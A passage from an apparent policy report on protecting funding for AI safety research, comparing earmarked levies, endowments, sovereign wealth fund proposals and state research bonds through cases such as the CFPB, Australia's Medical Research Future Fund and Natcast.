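Budget rules gave appropriators a reason to keep the cap low. Money held back by the cap counted as savings, which they could use to offset spending elsewhere in the same bill. Because the money stayed in the fund, they could count much of it again the next year. For example, with a $1 billion balance and a $100 million cap, they could claim up to $900 million in savings without cutting anything they wanted to fund. A Senate bill, S. 285, would ban this practice.

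Congress tripled the cap in 2015, but deposits dropped in fiscal 2018, and the balance fell every year from then through 2023. California's grant was 78% lower in 2024 than in 2018, and some states passed such cuts on to the organisations that help victims. The balance had recovered to about $3.5 billion by September 2025, but receipts remain erratic. According to the Office for Victims of Crime, companies' settlements to avoid prosecution brought in $1,069 million in fiscal 2025, over 40% of it in one month, but only $81 million in the first half of fiscal 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposes releasing $1.95 billion and expresses concern about the fund's health in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

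A cap tied to average receipts over, say, five years could have kept the grants steady. Congress instead set a new cap every year, so funding for victims' services fluctuated, which the cap was supposed to prevent.

### The Nuclear Waste Fund and a fee cut to zero

For three decades, American utilities paid the federal government to take away their used reactor fuel. The fee, a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, raised about $750 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tiny nuclear waste fee added up to billions* (2014). In return, the Energy Department signed contracts promising to start collecting the fuel by the end of January 1998, but it still hasn't taken any. Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors*, trace the failure to Congress's 1987 decision to consider only one burial site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The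 state's opposition has blocked appropriations for the site since 2010.

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* lists $62.9 billion of income and $11.5 billion of spending from 1983 to fiscal 2025. More than half of the income came from interest and other investment gains. In fiscal 2025, the investments earned about $1.9 billion, while the programme spent $22 million. The department's *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $12 million from the fund, the same as in each of the two previous years.

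The fees collected for nuclear waste disposal did very little for that purpose. They reduced the federal deficit as they arrived, while any spending on a burial site had to compete with other programmes in the yearly appropriations bills. The fund holds its balance in Treasury securities, so the government has already spent the cash on other things and owes it back.

In November 2013, a federal appeals court ruled for the utilities and state regulators who had sued to stop the fee. Judge Silberman's opinion (2013) ordered the energy secretary to propose a fee of zero until the government either followed the existing law or adopted a new plan (World Nuclear News, *Court orders halt to nuclear waste fees*). Congress had 90 days to act on the proposal (Power Magazine) but did not, and collection stopped in May 2014. AI companies would have a similar complaint if Congress collected a research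 levy and then refused to release the money.

### Replacing a programme's ordinary funding

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Prevention and Public Health Fund to expand spending on disease prevention. The money was mandatory and would have reached $2 billion a year by fiscal 2015. In 2012, Congress cut $6.25 billion from the fund over the next nine years to help pay for other measures, and it later took more through the Cures Act. Congress also used what remained to pay for existing work, such as the vaccination grant programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

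| Fiscal year | From the Prevention Fund ($ million) | From the regular budget ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 160 | 451 | 611 |
| 2015 | 210 | 401 | 611 |
| 2016 | 324 | 287 | 611 |

The Prevention Fund's earmarked contribution to the vaccination programme doubled in two years, but the programme gained nothing. Every dollar of the contribution went to vaccines, as the law allowed, so an audit of the fund alone would have found no problem.

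Earmarked money rarely replaces existing funding this completely. William Evans and Ping Zhang estimated in 2007 that each dollar of state lottery profit reserved for schools raised school spending by 50 to 70 cents. States offset the rest by spending less of their own money. At that rate, a $100 million AI levy might add $50 million to $70 million to research, though the comparison is loose. CAISI's regular appropriation is only about $10 million, so Congress could not take back much more than that from the centre itself. The larger danger would be cuts to AI research at NIST and NSF.

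Without an earmark, far less money may reach its intended purpose. Under their 1998 settlement with tobacco companies, states could spend the payments on anything. The Government Accountability Office found that from 2000 to 2005 they used about 23% of the money to close budget gaps and less than 4% on tobacco control.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress went beyond an earmark when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010. The bureau, which oversees banks and other lenders, gets its operating money from the Federal Reserve without an appropriation. Each quarter the Federal Reserve must transfer the amount the bureau's director determines is "reasonably necessary", up to a yearly ceiling. The ceiling was originally 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for the rising cost of public employees, according to the Congressional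 Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026).

The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in the bureau's favour left Congress free to change the sum. In July 2025, Congress lowered the cap from 12% to 6.5%, which reduced the fiscal 2025 ceiling from $823 million to $446 million. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman had first proposed zero. The Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Provisions Related to CFPB Funding* notes that the Senate parliamentarian reportedly advised that his proposal broke the rules for budget reconciliation. The bureau's previous leaders had already requested $494 million for that year, more than the new ceiling.

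Russell Vought, who was both acting director and White House budget director, then stopped asking for money and ran the bureau on its reserves. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2025) gave him a legal argument. By statute the transfers come from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and the office interpreted that phrase as profits after interest costs. The Federal Reserve was operating at a loss, so by that definition it had nothing to transfer.

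A federal judge rejected this interpretation on December 30, and ten days later Vought requested $145 million for the first three months of 2026 (Kaplinsky, 2026, *CFPB Does An About-face On Its Funding From Fed*). Two more judges have since agreed that "earnings" means revenue before expenses. The latest, Judge Ann Aiken, ruled on September 25, 2026, that the director must request what the bureau needs and that refusing to do so usurped Congress's power over spending (National Law Review, *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*).

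A director who is required to request funding can still decide how much to request. In July, Vought asked for $51.7 million, well under half of one quarter's share of the yearly ceiling (Vought, 2026, *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4*). He wrote that he was requesting the money only to comply with a court order, and that the bureau could do its job with "a significantly smaller budget".

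The courts have kept the bureau open in a much reduced form. A June ruling stopped the administration from dismissing nearly two-thirds of the staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The workforce still fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, according to a Government Accountability Office report described in Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*. National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* reports that the bureau began one public enforcement action in the year to June 2026. The bureau had previously averaged about 29 a year.

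Yearly appropriations might not have protected the bureau any better, since the same majority could have cut them and the same officials could have left them unspent. But the 2010 law made obstruction easier because it let one official choose the sum and described the money's source in a phrase that lawyers could dispute. An automatic transfer of a fixed amount would have avoided both problems, though it could not have forced the bureau's leaders to spend the money on enforcement.

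### How well the safeguards have worked

Voters have protected some funds by placing them beyond the legislature's ordinary powers. In 2011, California lawmakers tried to take $1 billion from early-childhood programmes that voters had funded through a tobacco tax in 1998. A state judge struck down the law because lawmakers could amend the voters' measure only to further its purposes. Wisconsin went further in 2014, when about 80% of voters approved a constitutional amendment to protect the state's transport fund. The state had moved roughly $1.4 billion out of the fund between 2003 and 2011. The amendment has been tested less, because the large transfers had already stopped. An AI levy in a state with ballot measures could use either form of protection. A federal levy realistically could not, since the US has no national ballot measures and its Constitution is extremely hard to amend.

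A trust protects earmarked money if someone other than the state has a right to it. In 2007, Wisconsin took $200 million from a fund that covers large malpractice claims. Doctors and hospitals had paid into the fund, which state law described as an irrevocable trust for them and injured patients. The state's supreme court ruled in 2010 that the doctors had a property interest in the money and that the state had to return it with lost earnings.

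Ohio's anti-smoking foundation had no such protection. In 2008 lawmakers decided to spend about $230 million of its endowment on other programmes. When the foundation's board tried to move most of the money to a national charity, lawmakers abolished the foundation. Ohio's supreme court upheld the decision in 2010, because a legislature had set the money aside by ordinary statute, which a later legislature could undo. Funding for public AI safety research looks more like Ohio's case than Wisconsin's, because the research benefits everyone a little and no group can easily claim the money as its property.

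Contracts with the people who pay into a fund have a mixed record at preventing diversion. In 2010, New Hampshire's supreme court stopped the state from taking $110 million from a malpractice insurer because policyholders had a contractual right to share the surplus. Connecticut's electricity customers lost their case over the efficiency funds in 2020, when a federal appeals court found that their agreements with the utilities gave them no right to control the money after the utilities had handed it over.

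The nuclear contracts were much clearer, but the government still didn't move the fuel. By 2024 it had paid about $11.1 billion in damages for breaking them, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Spent Fuel Storage Liability Increases While Other Countries Develop Geologic Repositories* (2024), nearly as much as the waste fund had spent in its entire history. The Energy Department's auditors estimated that another $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion would follow. The Congressional Research Service's *Contract Liability Arising from the Nuclear Waste Policy Act (NWPA) of 1982* explains that the damages come from the Judgment Fund, a standing account for claims against the government, rather than from the department's budget. Neither the department nor the appropriators therefore had to give up anything else to pay them.

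The department also gave itself easier terms in its contract for new reactors. Bowen and Ponangi found that the contract could let the department wait about 70 years before collecting any fuel. It also limits damages for missing the deadline to $5 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and may excuse the department entirely if the cause is "acts or inaction of Congress".

Bondholders get stronger protection. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the Supreme Court stopped New Jersey from repealing a promise to Port Authority bondholders that limited how the authority could use its revenue and reserves. States also have a strong practical reason to keep such promises, because breaking them makes future borrowing more expensive. But the protection covers repayment, so if a government borrowed against an AI levy, investors could insist that the levy continue and would have no reason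 to care whether the research was any good.

The main defence against replacement is maintenance-of-effort rules, which require a government to keep up its own spending to receive or use other money. The FDA's spending floors are one example. Such rules tend to fail when the minimum is too low. The 2009 stimulus act let states qualify for federal school money by keeping their own education spending at its 2006 level. The Education Department's inspector general warned that year that some states were cutting their own spending to the minimum and using federal money to fill the gap.

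A legislature can suspend automatic refunds meant to remove the temptation to take surplus money, as New York's did before insurers' refunds came due. Refunds also don't help the programme that loses the money, and they can give the companies that pay a reason to welcome a violation of the earmark.

A legal promise to pay has held up even after Congress withheld the money. The Affordable Care Act said the government "shall pay" insurers part of their losses on new health plans. Congress later blocked the usual sources of money for these payments but didn't repeal the promise. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the government still owed the insurers about $12 billion. The promise held because the law specified who would be paid and how to calculate each payment.

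Courts have generally protected earmarked money best when a specific person or company could show a right to a definite sum. They have done much less to make governments carry out the work the money was for.

### What an AI safety levy would need

A federal levy meant to supply $100 million a year for AI safety research could include the following terms:

1. On the first day of each fiscal year, the Treasury shall pay $100 million, adjusted for inflation, into the research fund. The payment needs no official's request and no further appropriation.
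2. The fund's managers shall spend the money only on studying how advanced AI systems fail or cause harm, testing for those failures, and finding ways to prevent them. They may not lend it or transfer it to another programme.
3. Developers shall pay a percentage of their gross revenue from frontier models, whether or not they make a profit. The Treasury shall set the percentage each year, up to a stated maximum, to meet the fund's needs.
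4. The fund may keep up to one year's spending in reserve. When the reserve is full, the Treasury shall lower the percentage.
5. If Congress cuts the regular budget for AI safety research below its average for the previous three years, adjusted for inflation, developers' total bill falls by the same amount as the cut.
6. When the fund's managers award a grant, they shall set aside its full cost. The government shall pay the researcher for all work done under the grant, even if it later closes the fund.
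7. Any developer that pays the levy, and any researcher with a grant, may sue to enforce these terms.

The automatic payment and the definition of revenue are meant to avoid the problems the CFPB had. The limit on the reserve would prevent a balance like the Crime Victims Fund's from building up, so developers would pay only for research the fund could carry out. Congress would also have to exempt the money from budget rules that count unspent balances as savings.

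The fifth term is deliberately milder than the FDA's rule, under which the agency can lose all its fees if its appropriation falls too far. Suppose Congress cut CAISI's $10 million to $6 million. Developers would owe $4 million less, so total funding would fall from $110 million to $102 million. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the same cut would eliminate the entire levy, and a developer that wanted to stop paying would only need to persuade Congress to make a small cut. Under the milder rule, each dollar Congress cuts still reduces research funding by two dollars. The rule would need to define the regular budget broadly enough to include related NSF grants, or Congress could cut those grants without reducing the levy.

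A later Congress could repeal any of these terms, and it might need only a simple majority in the Senate if it used reconciliation. Grants already awarded would be the hardest part to undo. If the fund committed $100 million a year to three-year grants and Congress abolished it at the end of the third year, about $100 million would still be set aside for unfinished work, covering two-thirds of the newest grants and one-third of the previous year's.

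## Endowments and sovereign research funds

An endowment gives a research programme its capital at the start, so the programme can continue without new money from later legislatures. The government has to provide much more money at once than a levy or an appropriation provides in a year, and it may later want the money back. Australia, Sweden, Denmark and the United States have all tried to set aside large sums for research outside the yearly budget, and how well the money lasted depended mostly on who owned it.

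### How large an endowment has to be

An endowment is invested capital from which the owner spends only a small share each year. That share, the payout rate, determines how much capital a budget needs:

capital = yearly spending ÷ payout rate

At a payout rate of 4%, spending $100 million a year takes $2.5 billion.

| Yearly budget | Capital at 3% | Capital at 4% | Capital at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
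| $10 million (about CAISI's appropriation) | $333 million | $250 million | $200 million |
| $80 million (about UK AISI's budget) | $2.7 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $100 million (Obernolte's figure for CAISI) | $3.3 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.0 billion |

A fund can sustain its payout rate forever only if its investments earn at least that rate after fees and inflation. Suppose a $2.5 billion fund pays out $100 million a year and raises that amount with inflation. The fund never shrinks in real terms if its investments return 4% above inflation, but it runs out of money in about 47 years if they return 3%.

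Research costs can also rise faster than other prices, because salaries take up much of the budget and AI companies compete for the same people. Let C be the capital, S the first year's spending, r the return above inflation, and g the yearly rise in research costs above inflation. After one year the fund holds C(1 + r) − S. To go on paying for the same amount of research, it must have grown as fast as its costs, to C(1 + g). Setting these two amounts equal gives:

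C = S ÷ (r − g)

If returns are 5% a year and costs rise by 2% a year, a fund that spends $100 million in its first year needs about $3.3 billion ($100 million ÷ 0.03) to last indefinitely. On the same assumptions, a $2.5 billion fund would last about 48 years.

No endowment can last forever if research costs grow as fast as its investments. This could be a problem for an American fund because federal trust funds, such as the Nuclear Waste Fund, normally hold Treasury securities. If those securities returned 2% a year above inflation, the fund would need $5 billion to spend $100 million a year even if costs only kept pace with inflation, and no amount would be enough if costs rose 2% a year faster than inflation. To seek higher returns, the fund would need Congress to let it buy shares, as Congress did for railway workers' pensions in 2001.

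Shares earn more on average, but their value fluctuates. If a $2.5 billion fund lost 30% in a year, a 4% payout would drop from $100 million to $70 million. Many endowments therefore base the payout on the fund's average value over several years. With a three-year average, the payout would fall only to $90 million at first, which gives researchers time to adjust.

An endowment doesn't make research cheaper for taxpayers. A government that borrows $2.5 billion at 4% to fund one pays $100 million a year in interest, the same amount the programme receives. The upfront cost is also harder to get through Congress, because scorekeepers would count a single payment to an outside foundation as $2.5 billion, but mandatory spending of $100 million a year as $1 billion over the ten-year budget window.

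A fund that spends its capital over a fixed period needs less money at the start than a perpetual endowment. With returns of 4% above inflation, about $1.4 billion would provide $100 million a year for 20 years. A fund of this kind could suit AI safety research if the work is most valuable before much more powerful systems arrive.

### Australia's Medical Research Future Fund

Australia's fund for medical research held A$25.3 billion (roughly US$17 billion) at the end of 2025, according to the Department of Finance's *Medical Research Future Fund*. The government built it up over five years, starting in August 2015 with A$1 billion from the uncommitted balance of an older health fund. Most of the rest came from savings in the health budget, including a single deposit of A$7.8 billion in 2019. Total deposits reached the planned A$20 billion in July 2020.

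Several bodies share control of the money. The Future Fund Board, which manages several public investment funds, chooses the investments at arm's length from ministers. Each year it sets the maximum the government may withdraw. The government then decides in its Budget how much of that amount to spend, and the health minister approves the grants.

The Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury's *Statutory Review of the Medical Research Future Fund Act 2015* (2024) explains how the Board calculates the ceiling. The Board multiplies the A$20 billion of deposits by the fund's target return, which is the central bank's interest rate plus 1.75 percentage points. It then adds a tenth of whatever the fund holds above A$20 billion, or subtracts a tenth of any shortfall. Finally, it deducts expenses and can adjust the result for unusual market conditions.

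The link to interest rates can lower the ceiling even when the fund is doing well. At an interest rate of 0.1%, the level throughout 2021, the main part of the formula comes to only A$370 million. A tenth of the fund's surplus added about A$200 million, and the Board set a ceiling of A$598 million for 2022–23.

Researchers had trouble planning because the ceiling changed every year and came only eight months before the money was available. Since 2018–19, the government has instead followed a ten-year spending plan. The current version provides A$650 million a year until 2033–34.

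| Financial year | Fund's net earnings (A$ million) | Ceiling (A$ million) | Research grants (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 2,159 | 579 | 598 |
| 2021–22 | 18 | 455 | 628 |
| 2022–23 | 931 | 598 | 650 |
| 2023–24 | 1,809 | 870 | 650 |
| 2024–25 | 2,057 | 973 | 650 |

In 2021–22 and 2022–23, the ceiling was too low to cover the plan, so the government added A$224.5 million from its general budget. This kept research funding steady, but researchers depended on ministers to make up the shortfall.

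An advisory board sets the research priorities. It has seven members appointed by ministers, plus the head of the National Health and Medical Research Council, the country's older medical research funder. The board writes a strategy every five years and a list of priorities every two, after consulting researchers and patients. The health minister has to consider the priorities but makes the final decision. A similar arrangement for AI safety would let the research agenda change without a new law, but would also let a minister steer money away from work that embarrassed the government.

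### The dispute over retained earnings

By the end of 2025, the Australian fund had earned A$9.1 billion and paid out A$3.8 billion. For 2025–26 the Board allowed withdrawals of up to A$1,055 million, but the plan still provided A$650 million. Research groups asked the government to release the full amount.

The departments' review describes the ten-year plan as a "non-legislative mechanism", which means ministers chose the A$650 million and could raise it without changing the law. The radio station 2LT, however, attributed the gap to a cap that Parliament enacted in 2021.

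Australia's Medical Research Future Fund (MRFF) could pay out about A$1.4 billion a year for ten years and end with roughly the same balance, according to the Parliamentary Budget Office's *Alternative MRFF disbursements allocated to the ten year medical research plan* (2025). This estimate does not account for inflation, so the balance would buy less by the end.

The office's other projections suggest that an annual payout of a little under A$900 million would roughly preserve the fund's purchasing power. At 2.5% inflation, the A$24.5 billion that the fund held in June 2025 would have to grow to about A$32 billion by mid-2036. The office projects A$33.9 billion if the government pays out A$750 million a year and A$30.1 billion if it pays out A$1 billion. Researchers had good grounds to complain about A$650 million, but an annual payout of A$1.4 billion would have gradually used up the endowment's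 real value.

The government moved towards the researchers' position in the May 2026 Budget. Research Australia's *Health and medical research and innovation gets budget lift* reports an extra A$508.5 million over four years from 2026–27, and a yearly payout of A$1 billion from 2030–31. The Association of Australian Medical Research Institutes calculated from the budget papers that the payout would be only about A$745 million in 2029–30, according to The Point's *Medical research funding boost hailed as a really big win* (2026). A federal election is due before the main increase, to A$1 billion, and the next government could drop it.

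The 2024 review recommended replacing the Board's ceiling with a fixed sum in law. Ministers could change the sum after consulting the Board, but Parliament could reject the change. A fixed sum would give researchers more certainty than the present plan, but it would also remove the Board's power to stop ministers from withdrawing too much. The review suggested that the Board could then make riskier, longer-term investments.

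The Australian government owns the medical fund's capital, so Parliament can close the fund and use the money elsewhere. The fund's first deposit came from a similar fund that the government was winding up. In 2019, Parliament closed the Education Investment Fund, which was meant for university buildings and research facilities, and put its roughly A$4 billion into disaster relief.

### Swedish and Danish foundations

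Sweden funded research foundations with assets from its wage-earner funds. A Social Democratic government had set up these funds in 1983, using taxes on companies to buy shares on behalf of employees. Business leaders hated them, and the centre-right government that took office in 1991 dissolved them. Westerberg's *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* describes this as an ideological decision. Moving the assets to research foundations and public venture capital funds was meant to improve the business climate, compensate the companies that had paid the taxes, and make it very hard for a later Social Democratic government to revive the funds.

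About SEK 18 billion went to Sweden's research foundations, according to KK-stiftelsen's *Förnyare i forskningslandskapet* (2019). Under Swedish law, a foundation has no owner. It holds its own property and must use it for the purpose in its founding deed, which the government cannot rewrite at will.

The Social Democrats returned to power in 1994 and took the power to appoint the foundations' boards, to regain some control. They also cut the budgets of the state research councils, expecting the foundations to fill part of the gap. A later centre-right government gave up the power to appoint the boards. The foundations kept their capital throughout, but their endowments could not prevent the state from replacing some of its own research funding with foundation money.

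The two foundations with the clearest figures spent much more than they received at the start:

- **Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research.** It began with about SEK 6 billion for science, engineering and medicine. By 2008 it had paid out around SEK 9 billion and still held almost SEK 9 billion, according to the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. Consumer prices had risen by only 21% over the period, so its capital had grown in real terms.
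- **Knowledge Foundation.** It began with SEK 3.6 billion in 1994 and has since funded projects worth more than SEK 12 billion, according to the Knowledge Foundation. It supports newer universities that work with companies.

Strong share prices in the 1990s helped, and a fund that started just before a crash would have done worse. Even with good returns, the larger foundation was not permanent. According to a study it commissioned (Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, 2014), its finite funds could not meet the permanent need for strategic research, and the state would eventually have to resume paying.

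Denmark's parliament created the Danish National Research Foundation in 1991 with DKK 2 billion. The foundation has its own board and invests and spends its own capital, mainly on research centres that receive support for up to ten years. In 2008 parliament added DKK 3 billion, which was meant to keep the foundation going until 2036. Parliament therefore had to make only two large funding decisions in the foundation's first 17 years, but it will have to make another if it wants the foundation to continue.

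### Natcast and the $7.4 billion

Natcast's planners wanted an institution that could last for decades. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that, according to a former member of a committee that advised the US Commerce Department on semiconductors, the planners hoped to keep Natcast "separated from the vagaries of annual government funding". But instead of an endowment, Natcast received a promise of future payments.

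The CHIPS and Science Act required the Commerce Department to establish a national semiconductor research centre. In April 2023, the department announced that a new private non-profit would run it. The department chose a selection committee, which chose the trustees. That October, the trustees incorporated the non-profit, Natcast, in Delaware, using documents very close to the department's own drafts. On January 16, 2025, four days before President Trump took office, the department signed a ten-year agreement to pay Natcast up to $7.4 billion.

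The Commerce Department's agreement with Natcast was supposed to bind the next administration. It required the department to pay Natcast every year and whenever Natcast met certain milestones, and it limited the government's power to cancel. On August 25, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared the agreement void. In his letter to Natcast's chief executive, Lutnick (2025) objected to the payment and cancellation terms as an attempt to constrain future administrations.

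His legal argument rested on a 1945 law that bars agencies from creating corporations to do their work unless another law specifically authorizes it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) found no such authorization in the CHIPS Act. It noted that Congress knew how to provide one, because the same Act told the Energy Secretary to establish a named non-profit foundation. Zhang reports that the office had informally advised the previous administration that the plan was legal. The office now called that advice mistaken.

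The administration weakened Natcast before finding a legal reason to end it. According to one of Zhang's sources, the department withheld approvals from the start of Trump's term, which stopped Natcast from making new research awards or building its planned facilities. After Lutnick's letter, Natcast laid off most of its staff, and three research facilities lost their federal funding.

The money stayed with semiconductor research. NIST, which took over the centre, invited proposals of at least $10 million and urged applicants to offer taxpayers a financial return. Former officials told Zhang they expected this to favour quick product development over exploratory work. An AI safety programme could easily change in the same way, keeping its budget while officials spent it on helping companies sell AI.

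### Why ownership made the difference

The main legal difference is whether the research body already owned the capital. Sweden's foundations did, so a hostile government would have had to take their property. Natcast had to wait for each payment, so Lutnick could stop the money with a letter, leaving Natcast to decide whether to sue.

| Fund | Owner of the capital | Simplest way for a government to reduce research spending |
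|---|---|---|
| Australia's medical fund | The federal government | Approve a lower payout in the Budget |
| Swedish foundations | The foundations | Cut other public research and let the foundations fill the gap |
| Danish National Research Foundation | The foundation | Let the capital run out |
| Natcast | The federal government, until it made each payment | Withhold the next payment |

Legal authorization also mattered. Lutnick would have lost his main argument if Congress had created Natcast by name, although he could still have delayed the payments. If Natcast had already held all $7.4 billion, the government could still have called the transfer illegal, but it would probably have needed a court order to recover the money.

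Owning its assets protects an institution less if the government controls the institution. Congress created the US Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent non-profit, with a board chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate. In March 2025, the administration removed most of the board, installed its own leadership and transferred the institute's headquarters to another federal agency. A judge ruled the takeover unlawful in May, but an appeals court put her ruling on hold in June.

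Public control can also weaken a foundation's legal claim to its property. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for constitutional purposes, partly because the government permanently appointed most of its directors. A research foundation with a similar board would have trouble arguing that the government had taken private property. Ohio's anti-smoking foundation, also a public body, could not keep its endowment.

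A US endowment for AI safety research would therefore be safest if Congress authorized a named foundation, funded it in full, and let the president appoint only a minority of the board. Scientific societies and universities could choose the other members. But voters would then have very little control over how the foundation spent $2.5 billion of public money.

In 2014 Congress created the Foundation for Food and Agriculture Research and gave it $200 million, which the foundation had to match with money from other sources. Matching brings in outside support, but an AI safety foundation would need rules to keep AI companies from gaining influence by supplying the matching funds.

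### Wealth funds built from AI companies

A government could also endow research with shares in AI companies. U.S. Senator Sanders introduced the largest proposal of this kind, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), on June 18, 2026. It would require companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI receipts to issue enough new shares to give the government half of all their stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, leaving its existing owners with half the company. If the company later issued more shares, it would owe the government a matching number.

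Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion, AP reported. It would pay out 5% of its average market value each year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for every American.

That payout is uncertain. The bill authorizes the money but does not appropriate it. Sanders expects the cash to come from company dividends, and the fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He acknowledged that many AI companies don't yet make a profit. If the companies paid dividends worth 0.5% of their stock, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person.

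The bill would spend the money on direct payments to the public and on needs such as health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. It doesn't mention AI safety research. Congress could perhaps fund some of that research under these broad purposes, but researchers would have to compete for the money with direct payments to voters.

The bill addresses safety through control of the companies. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and place representatives on company boards to promote goals that include worker welfare and public safety, which the representatives could put ahead of profit. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says a commissioner would have expertise in AI safety. But the bill itself requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI, so a former product manager could qualify after two years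 away from the industry.

The main objection is that the government would profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. Senator Angus King, a Maine independent, called this a "built-in conflict of interest" in an interview with *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026). He asked whether the government would pass a rule that reduced the profits of a company it partly owned. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that the government also buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

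The government already has some interest in the companies' success because it taxes their profits. Half ownership would make that interest much larger, and yearly payments to citizens would make it visible to every voter. To limit personal conflicts, the bill bars commissioners from owning shares in the companies. But Congress would still have a conflict, because it would decide both the payments and the safety rules.

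The same problem would be worse for researchers who relied on the fund. If they found that a leading model was dangerous, the news could lower the value of the shares that funded their salaries. Their budget would also fall in an AI market crash, when companies might be cutting their own safety teams.

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in April 2026 to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to Sanders' summary, Anthropic has proposed national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. Trump has also shown interest in public ownership, and his February 2025 order called for a sovereign wealth fund. DeHaven notes that no formal fund exists and that a president cannot create one by executive order. As Roll Call, AP and Leddy describe them, these proposals aim to share wealth and don't reserve money for safety research.

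### An endowed institute for AI governance

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes something closer to an endowment for AI safety. It calls for an independent institute with about 14 resident scholars, a budget of roughly $12 million a year, and an irrevocable endowment that would prevent its funders from influencing the research. At a 4% payout rate, the endowment would need to be $300 million, or $400 million if the institute's costs rose as in the earlier example.

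The scholars would study questions such as whether companies' safety commitments change their behaviour and how countries could verify an agreement on AI. They would not test models or need access to them. Wallsten compares this division of labour to the one in nuclear weapons work, where Los Alamos built the bomb and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out strategies for living with it. His proposal would therefore endow part of AI safety, broadly defined, but not the model testing and technical research that CAISI and UK AISI support.

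Wallsten wants the institute to be independent of any host institution because funding doesn't protect a research group from its host. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, which he attributes to a poor fit with the university's governance rather than a lack of funds. He also warns that an institute's founders can shape its work for decades through their choice of board and mandate. An irrevocable endowment makes those choices harder to correct, so he wants a structure that allows the institute to close if it stops being useful.

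The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, is already a private endowment whose work includes AI risk. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held shares worth about $130 billion. It pledged $25 billion to health research and to technical work on making society more resilient to AI. The pledge could pay for far more research than any public programme now does, but the foundation's wealth depends heavily on the success of one AI company.

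A public foundation could accept shares in AI companies, sell them gradually, and buy a broad mix of investments. AP put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion in June 2026, so a one-time contribution of about 0.26% of its stock would be worth $2.5 billion. Once it had sold the shares, the foundation would miss any further rise in Anthropic's value, but its researchers could publish bad news about the company without cutting their own budget.

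## Voter-approved bonds for state research institutes

A state that lacks the capital for an endowment can borrow money for research. Since 2004, voters in California and Texas have authorized $22.9 billion in general obligation bonds for medical research. The states repay these bonds from general taxes. No state appears to have proposed a bond specifically for AI safety research, but a science bond on California's March 2028 ballot is broad enough to pay for some.

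### From the ballot to a grant

In November 2026, Californians approved Proposition 38, an $8.4 billion bond for immune system research. Its terms, in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, follow the usual pattern for a research bond.

The vote gives the state permission to borrow but doesn't raise money. When researchers need funds, a finance committee of the state's treasurer, controller and finance director decides how many bonds to sell. It can spread the sales over many years, so the state doesn't pay interest on money that nobody is ready to spend. The treasurer sells each batch to investors and puts the proceeds in a research fund. Before a sale, the research fund can borrow from the General Fund, which pays for most of the state's public services.

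A board then sets priorities and invites applications. Scientists with no ties to the applicants can review the proposals, and the board votes on which to fund. The state uses its General Fund to repay the investors with interest, whether or not the research succeeds.

### What a later legislature can stop

Proposition 38 gives standing permission to spend the bond money and make the debt payments, so both continue even if the legislature fails to pass a budget, a protection CAISI lacks.

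Changing the measure is also difficult. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber and the governor's signature, and it must further the measure's purposes. Only voters can change how the bond money is divided or what it is for. The 2004 measure that created California's stem-cell institute required a 70% vote in each chamber for amendments.

Bonds that the state hasn't sold yet are a less secure source of funding. Investors have a contractual right to repayment, but nobody has a similar right to make the state borrow more. California's constitution lets the legislature reduce a voter-approved bond to the amount already borrowed. It is less clear whether lawmakers could use that power on a citizens' initiative like Proposition 38, which prohibits such changes. The finance committee could also decide that further sales aren't "necessary or desirable".

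A state budget crisis can interrupt bond funding even when no one has decided to cut research. In December 2008, California froze the short-term loans that support bond-funded projects between bond sales, and the state's stem-cell institute had to plan for running out of cash the following year.

A bond measure also authorizes a fixed sum. If a state borrows $300 million a year for ten years and repays each loan over 20, the research money stops after the tenth year, but taxpayers keep paying until about the thirtieth. To get more bond money, the institute needs voters to approve another measure while the state is still repaying the first.

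### The stem-cell institute in California

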